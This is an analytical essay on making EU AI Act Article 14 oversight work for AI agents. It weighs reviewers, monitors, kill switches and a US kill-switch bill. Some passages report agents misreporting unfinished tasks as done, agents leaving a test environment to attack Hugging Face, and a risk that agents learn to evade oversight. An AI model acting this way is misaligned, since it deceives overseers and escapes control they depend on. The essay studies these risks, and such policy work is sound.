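Suppose the employer had made the agent pause for approval and, when investigating the nurse's complaint, finds that the overseer approved her rejection. The overseer's name is in the log, and disciplining one employee is much easier than finding out why a model misread a scan. Critics call such an overseer a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs the blame for a system they did not really control.

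The idea draws on the history of aviation. Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang argued in 2015 that responsibility for accidents had stayed focused on pilots even as automation took over more of the flying. In a 2023 law review article, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price more broadly criticized laws that put a person into an automated process without making that person's role clear. An overseer needs time, information and authority to correct mistakes, but someone who is there only to take the blame can do so without them.

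Perez places Melanie Fink's commentary on Article 14 within the research on these human roles. Article 14's stated aim of reducing risks favours the first role, and it imposes no personal duties on the overseer. But an overseer can still lose their job or reputation, and a company under investigation can blame the problem on the overseer's approval.

If the screen had warned that the nurse's scan was hard to read and the overseer had approved the rejection without opening the scan, the employer could fairly criticize the overseer. But the employer has to consider what the overseer could have done with the time and information available. With 30 hours and two minutes per check, the overseer could examine only 900 of the 1,200 applications. It would be unfair to blame them for missing a mistake among the other 300, because the employer's staffing decision left no time to check those.

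The overseer can do even less when the wrong information comes from the clinic's agent. They might notice that the CV gives eleven years and the reference gives eleven months. They could delay the rejection and call the clinic, but they couldn't check the clinic's records or correct its agent before it answered the next employer.

### Why liability is not the same as oversight

The law can still hold someone responsible without finding a person who made every choice. Employers are generally liable for harm their staff cause at work, and a carmaker can be liable for a defective part it bought from a supplier. Similarly, the AI Act makes the vendor the provider of the whole recruitment agent, including two models that other companies built.

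This reply is persuasive on compensation and penalties. It would be unfair to make the nurse prove which model misread her CV before she could make a claim. If a single company is responsible, she can claim against it, and it can try to recover some of the cost from its suppliers. The company also has a reason to choose its suppliers more carefully.

But liability determines who must answer for harm, usually after it has happened, while oversight requires somebody to notice a problem and act in time. OpenAI was clearly responsible for its 1,200 agents, yet for days it did not know that they had attacked another company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, although it had no responsibility for the agents.

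The threat of liability can lead companies to improve oversight, but the strength of that incentive depends on how many people discover the error. Suppose the agent's errors cause 50 wrongful rejections and a court would award each applicant €3,000. If all 50 applicants bring claims, the employer owes €150,000, and paying a second overseer for 30 hours looks cheap. If only one finds out and brings a claim, the employer owes €3,000 and may decide the extra checks aren't worth the money.

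The incentive also works best between companies that can negotiate. A vendor worried about lawsuits can demand better logs from a model developer or switch to another developer. The employer can't negotiate access to the systems of every clinic that might answer a reference request. A court could order the employer to compensate the nurse because it relied on the clinic's answer, but the overseer still couldn't have seen how the clinic's agent arrived at the figure of eleven months.

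## Proposals for making oversight duties fit agents

Engineers can't tell what to build from a rule that makes their company liable for the nurse's rejection. A vendor designing the recruitment agent today has to work out how much oversight Article 14 will require from December 2027. The article can be read flexibly, so that oversight varies with the risk and nobody has to review every step, or strictly, so that a vendor may not sell a high-risk system that people can't effectively oversee.

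### The flexible and strict readings

The flexible reading relies on two qualifications. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with the system's risks, autonomy and context, and paragraph 4 requires overseers to have certain abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Paragraph 5 also supports this reading, because it sets a specific rule for biometric matches, which suggests that legislators deliberately chose not to set one for recruitment.

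The strict reading relies on paragraph 1, which requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively and makes no exception for systems that are too fast or too complicated to oversee. Paragraph 3 also ties oversight to autonomy, so a more autonomous system should get more oversight. Nannini and colleagues read the Act's requirements strictly when they conclude that agents with untraceable drift cannot currently comply.

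In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue on ethical grounds that companies should defer deploying high-risk agents until certain conditions for overseeing them exist. They think current systems don't meet those conditions. But they leave open whether deploying such an agent would breach Article 14, because what counts as "commensurate" oversight depends on the case.

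The two readings conflict less than they seem to. "Commensurate" and "proportionate" qualify the measures and the overseer's abilities, but nothing qualifies "effectively" in paragraph 1. The article is best read as flexible about methods but strict about the result, so a vendor can replace step-by-step review with another method as long as oversight is effective.

On a purely flexible reading, the recruitment vendor could probably offer a stop control, a ten-minute hold on emails and a check of one application in five. It could call these measures proportionate to the harm, since a wrongly rejected applicant loses a chance at one job. On a strict reading, the vendor would also have to account for the 83 faulty applications that this sample misses, perhaps by having a program check every CV summary against the lines it quotes. The seller of a general office agent with no fixed list of tools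 would find it much harder to show that anything catches the agent's errors.

The strict reading is hard to apply in practice because the Act gives no figure for "effective". One vendor's overseers might catch 60% of errors and another's 95%, and both vendors could claim to comply. No court has had to decide what level is enough, since Article 14 doesn't apply yet.

### Deciding what the overseer is for

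Crootof, Kaminski and Price advise legislators to decide what a person is supposed to do in an automated process before they require one. The roles they discuss include correcting errors, acting as a backstop when the system fails, protecting the dignity of the people affected and slowing a process down. In the recruitment example, these call for quite different work:

| Role | What the overseer does | What the overseer needs |
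|---|---|---|
| Correct individual mistakes | Compares summaries with CVs | Two minutes per application and the power to change a result |
| Find faults across many cases | Compares results by job and type of document | Good statistics and some training in reading them |
| Act in an emergency | Halts outgoing email | Control of the mailbox, and practice |
| Give applicants a hearing | Talks to people who object | Real reasons and the power to reopen a decision |
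| Slow the process down | Holds every rejection for a day | Very little |

Article 14(4) covers parts of the first three rows without ranking them. An overseer with 30 hours can't do all three well, since checking every CV would take 40 hours by itself. If the law named the role, the employer would know how the overseer should use the time, and a regulator could test whether the overseer was able to do the job, using planted errors for the first role and a timed drill for the third.

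This advice replaces the assumption that any trained person near the system is a safeguard with the assumption that legislators can predict which failures matter. A law that required only an emergency overseer would not help the nurse, whose rejection never looked like an emergency. The advice is a legal argument, and no experiment shows that naming the role improves oversight.

### Setting limits before the agent starts

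Baum and colleagues would move much of the overseer's work to the time before the agent acts, which they call anticipatory oversight. Whoever deploys the agent writes what they call a normative agenda, with four kinds of content. For the recruitment agent, it might include:

- **Purposes:** find the best-qualified applicants for each job, and prefer a late answer to a wrong one.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** read applications and enter scores, but do not search social media.
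- **Considerations:** a career break should not count against anyone.
- **Escalation triggers:** hand the case to the overseer if a scan is hard to read or a reference contradicts the CV.

The agent then works without asking permission for each step. Afterwards the employer reviews what it did, looks for gaps in the agenda and revises it for the next run. A person can still intervene while the agent is working, and the triggers determine when the agent has to call someone in.

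The paper's main example is an agent that manages the correspondence of a research-group leader. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full calendar. Over a week, though, the refusals fall mostly on students asking for supervision, because their requests tend to come at short notice. Nobody could see this pattern from a single refusal, but the leader could see it by looking at the whole week with the commitment to students in mind.

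This approach doesn't require a person to keep pace with the agent, and it suits work that has no single output. But triggers catch only patterns that stand out. Suppose the recruitment agent normally rejects 80% of applicants, but misreads 12 of the 60 CVs that are two-column scans and rejects those applicants. If it rejects the rest at its normal rate, it would reject about 50 of the 60 instead of the usual 48. Chance often moves that number by three, so a trigger based on rejection rates would probably not fire.

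Anticipatory oversight also assumes that the employer can say in advance what it cares about, and that the agent will keep to it. Boundaries are the easiest part to enforce, because the employer can withhold access. An agent without a web browser can't search social media. Considerations depend on the model's judgment, which is less reliable. Baum and colleagues cite research by Kilov and colleagues in which language models handled tidy ethical cases well but struggled to pick out what mattered from noisy text. They also cite live tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. An employer that inspects a run should therefore check its own mailbox and database, not only the agent's report.

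Baum and colleagues describe no trial of their method, and they acknowledge that a company could produce agendas and inspection reports that look like control and change nothing. They argue that the method is compatible with Article 14 because readable records would help the overseer monitor the system under point (a), and revisable agendas, together with technical safeguards, would help the overseer override and stop it under points (d) and (e). The claim about overriding and stopping is the least convincing, because a revised agenda improves the next run but can't recall an email sent during the current one. Those two powers would therefore depend almost entirely on the safeguards.

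Baum and colleagues also argue that the person who sets the agenda must answer for harm within their role even if they did nothing wrong. That person is open to blame only if they can neither justify what happened nor offer a good excuse. The nurse's complaint would therefore go first to whoever set the agent's terms, rather than to the overseer who clicked "approve". This account covers a single person supervising agents and does not yet extend to institutions such as the employer, or to agents that negotiate with one another. Baum and colleagues also leave open whether a deployer that writes its own agenda might become the provider under Article 25.

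### Holding only the steps that others depend on

Even with good limits, a person should see some actions before they happen. Nannini and colleagues describe a range of autonomy, from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that need none. Selective approval falls in between: the agent pauses a risky step and everything that depends on it, and continues with the rest.

Suppose the 1,200 applications are for six jobs, and 200 of them are scans. The overseer could divide the work like this:

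| When | What the overseer checks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The scoring rules for six jobs, at 20 minutes each | 2 hours |
| During the run | 200 scanned CVs, at two minutes each, before the agent scores those applicants or emails them | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| After the run | One in five of the other 1,000 applications, at two minutes each | 6 hours 40 minutes |

That is about 15 hours, half the time the overseer has. The agent shouldn't start on a job until the overseer has approved the job's scoring rule, because every score depends on it, while a doubtful scan delays only one applicant.

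Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than single requests, which gives some support to this division of work, although the evidence doesn't come from people checking CVs.

Selective approval works only if somebody knows which steps depend on which, and these dependencies can be hard to identify. If the agent fills the last interview slots while the nurse's scan is waiting, the overseer's approval comes too late to help her. To prevent this, the vendor would have to reserve a slot for each held application or hold the invitations too. Dependencies are harder to predict when agents change their plans as they work. Pausing only one branch of the work, as the frameworks in Khan's tests did, is safe only if the other changes are independent of it.

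The schedule above would probably protect the nurse, but only because it treats scans as risky. If the vendor had never noticed the problem with scans, her application would fall in the group where the overseer checks one in five, after the emails have gone out.

### Letting software do the watching

All these methods use human attention, so another option is to let automated monitoring count towards the oversight duty. *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a thread on the European Commission's Futurium forum, describes this option in some detail. Software would allow each consequential action, deny it or send it to a person, and would record the reason. It would also report how certain it was, since a risk score of 0.4 means little if the true figure could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85. A cautious employer would send more of the uncertain cases to its overseer. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the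 idea in the thread, compares it to the way banks score every payment and show only a small fraction to staff. He also promotes a tool that does this for agents, but the thread contains no test results for it.

Under the current text, a monitor can't replace the overseer entirely, because paragraph 1 requires oversight by natural persons. Under paragraph 3, the vendor can still build in a monitor that chooses what the overseer sees. Whether that is enough would depend on how well the person and the monitor perform together. To let software substitute for the overseer, a legislator would have to specify when it may do so and how reliable it must be.

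An obvious objection is that somebody then has to oversee the monitor. Remy Wehrung argues in the same thread that a monitor nobody can audit just moves the opacity from the model to its supervisor, so companies would be proving compliance using a monitor they couldn't check. Sirkkavaara proposes publishing the monitor's code in response. This works for simple rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the list of applicants. It helps less if the monitor is itself a language model, since its code would not explain its judgments.

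Testing is a better answer. Suppose the employer plants 60 known errors and the monitor catches all of them. If the monitor really missed 5% of such errors, the chance of a perfect result would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

So the true miss rate for those errors is probably below 5%. Preparing 60 false applications takes far less time than reading 1,200 real ones, and it gives a person evidence about the monitor without requiring a second monitor to check the first.

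The test covers only errors that someone thought to plant. If the monitor uses the same CV-reading model as the agent, it may misread the same scans and miss the agent's errors. An employer should therefore prefer a monitor built on a different model or, better still, a simple program that compares dates. Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, could lead agents to evade oversight. If that happens, a monitor that passed its test might miss more errors a few months later.

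Wehrung also argues that monitoring an agent is no substitute for setting limits in advance. If an agent has permission to read, export and delete data, a monitor might catch it using these abilities in a harmful order, but somebody should first have to justify giving it all three.

### Requiring stops in several places

Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it, from the model to the power supply. Authorities would also get emergency powers to order halts in the underlying infrastructure. Authorities and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence that a decision to stop an agent must be based on.

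The duty addresses the assumption that one button can stop the whole system. Suppose the vendor can halt the recruitment agent's program and the employer can close its mailbox. Either action would stop the emails. If each control independently fails one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred. But extra controls also make it more likely that someone will stop a system that is working properly. If the vendor and the employer would each wrongly halt 2% of runs, together they would wrongly halt about 4%. That rate is tolerable in recruitment, but it might be too high for a system that hospitals rely on all day.

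Perez's study of incidents only partly supports the proposal, because most of the autonomous systems that lacked a technical means of stopping were vehicles and robots. No country has tried the proposal in full.

It also assumes that the people at the different sites will coordinate and can stop the right thing. Perez describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it quickly withdrew both models from everyone, a much broader stop than the order required. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the method of bypassing safeguards that had worried the government.

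Perez highlights the staged return because existing laws have almost no rules on when a stopped system may start again. On a smaller scale, the recruitment employer would also need someone to decide whether fixing one misread CV was enough to restart the run, or whether the vendor first had to test other scans.

The second part of Perez's proposal covers what happens when a stop fails, and includes fallbacks that do not depend on AI. The employer would need staff who can finish the job by hand. If the agent halted halfway, the remaining 600 applications would take them 50 hours at five minutes each. This works only if the staff can still assess CVs, so the employer would have to keep them in practice.

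### Agents under separate control

Nugteren proposes that agents carry verifiable identifiers, so that an investigator can establish which ones took part in an exchange. Providers would also keep structured records of what their agents send and receive. They would test agents from different companies together, and standards bodies would then turn the results into rules. None of these proposals lets the employer's overseer see inside the clinic's agent, which answered the reference request.

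With these in place, the employer could prove what its agent had asked the clinic's agent and what reply it received, which would make the nurse's case much easier to reconstruct. But an identifier doesn't give the overseer any power over the clinic's agent, and someone still has to be willing to share the records. Nugteren describes the technology as at an early stage and recommends starting with pilot projects.

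Another proposal would extend the duties to more agents. Nugteren reports Yousefi and colleagues' (2025) idea of a "Risk Jump", which would classify a highly autonomous agent as high-risk whatever its purpose. This would cover a general office agent that ends up ranking job applications by itself. The law would then have to measure autonomy, and Nugteren suggests looking at whether an agent can start actions unprompted and how sensitive its tools are. Access to a bank account, for example, is more sensitive than access to a search engine. However, wider coverage would not make oversight more effective. If overseers can't follow the agents that Article 14 already covers, applying it to thousands more would mainly add paperwork.

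### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, resembles parts of Perez's proposal. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. The bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Suspending only particular accounts would allow a narrower halt than Anthropic's in June, if the company can tell which accounts pose the risk.

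After a serious enough incident, the department could order a company to use any of these measures. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users and operators as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance itself, for instance by an audit or inspection, whereas Article 14 contains no such check. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Apart from these appeals, the bill has no procedure for deciding when a system may restart.

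The department would also have to consider the risk that halting a model could disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as gentler measures, such as slowing the model down or moving dependent services to an earlier version. This addresses the assumption that stopping is safe, but the department could consider these points and still leave them out of its rules.

The bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. The recruitment vendor would almost certainly be too small, though the companies behind its models might not be. The nurse's rejection would not qualify as an incident under the bill, which covers events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown, and a model's pursuit of a goal that its developer or operator did not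 intend.

The maximum fine for defying an order, $20 million a day, would affect companies very differently depending on their revenue. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the fine would be nearly 15 times that. A company that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day and could, in theory, pay the fine and keep defying the order. The bill also lets the department refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could go to court.

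Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, which is how that attack began. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover the attack, because the bill defines red-teaming (adversarial testing) as taking place in a controlled environment and OpenAI's agents had left theirs. The exclusion also covers "other structured testing", though, which the bill does not define.

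In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump threatened before the elections to veto Democratic legislation, but that AI is one of the few subjects with bipartisan support.

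### Vietnam, Singapore and the European standards

Under Article 12 of Vietnam's AI law, authorities can already suspend a system temporarily after a serious incident. The grace period that Baker McKenzie describes would probably give a recruitment agent already in use until 1 March 2027 to comply with the law's new duties. Like the American bill, Article 12 lets a public authority act when the company doesn't. But both depend on somebody recognising an incident, which is difficult when the harm consists of many ordinary-looking rejections.

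Singapore has taken a softer approach. In 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI as guidance for organisations. Nugteren notes that the framework recognises risks that arise when several agents interact, including one agent's mistakes spreading quickly to others. Article 14 doesn't mention these risks. But because the framework is guidance, it can't give an overseer or a regulator any new power to stop an agent.

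For the recruitment vendor, the European standard on human oversight may matter more than any of these proposals. Once the Commission has formally recognised a standard, the law presumes that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The experts who write the oversight standard could therefore settle much of the dispute between the flexible and strict readings.

The standards were running late. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft, prEN 18229-1, had not reached public consultation by early 2026, although a related standard on quality management finished its consultation that January. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, aimed to complete the set by the end of 2026 and planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a successful consultation vote.

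The Future Society, a policy organisation, has predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". If the final text only lists the controls and screens a vendor must supply, a vendor could comply even if its overseers catch almost no errors. Requiring vendors to measure how many errors their overseers find, under realistic conditions and workloads, would give "effectively" a meaning that a regulator could check.
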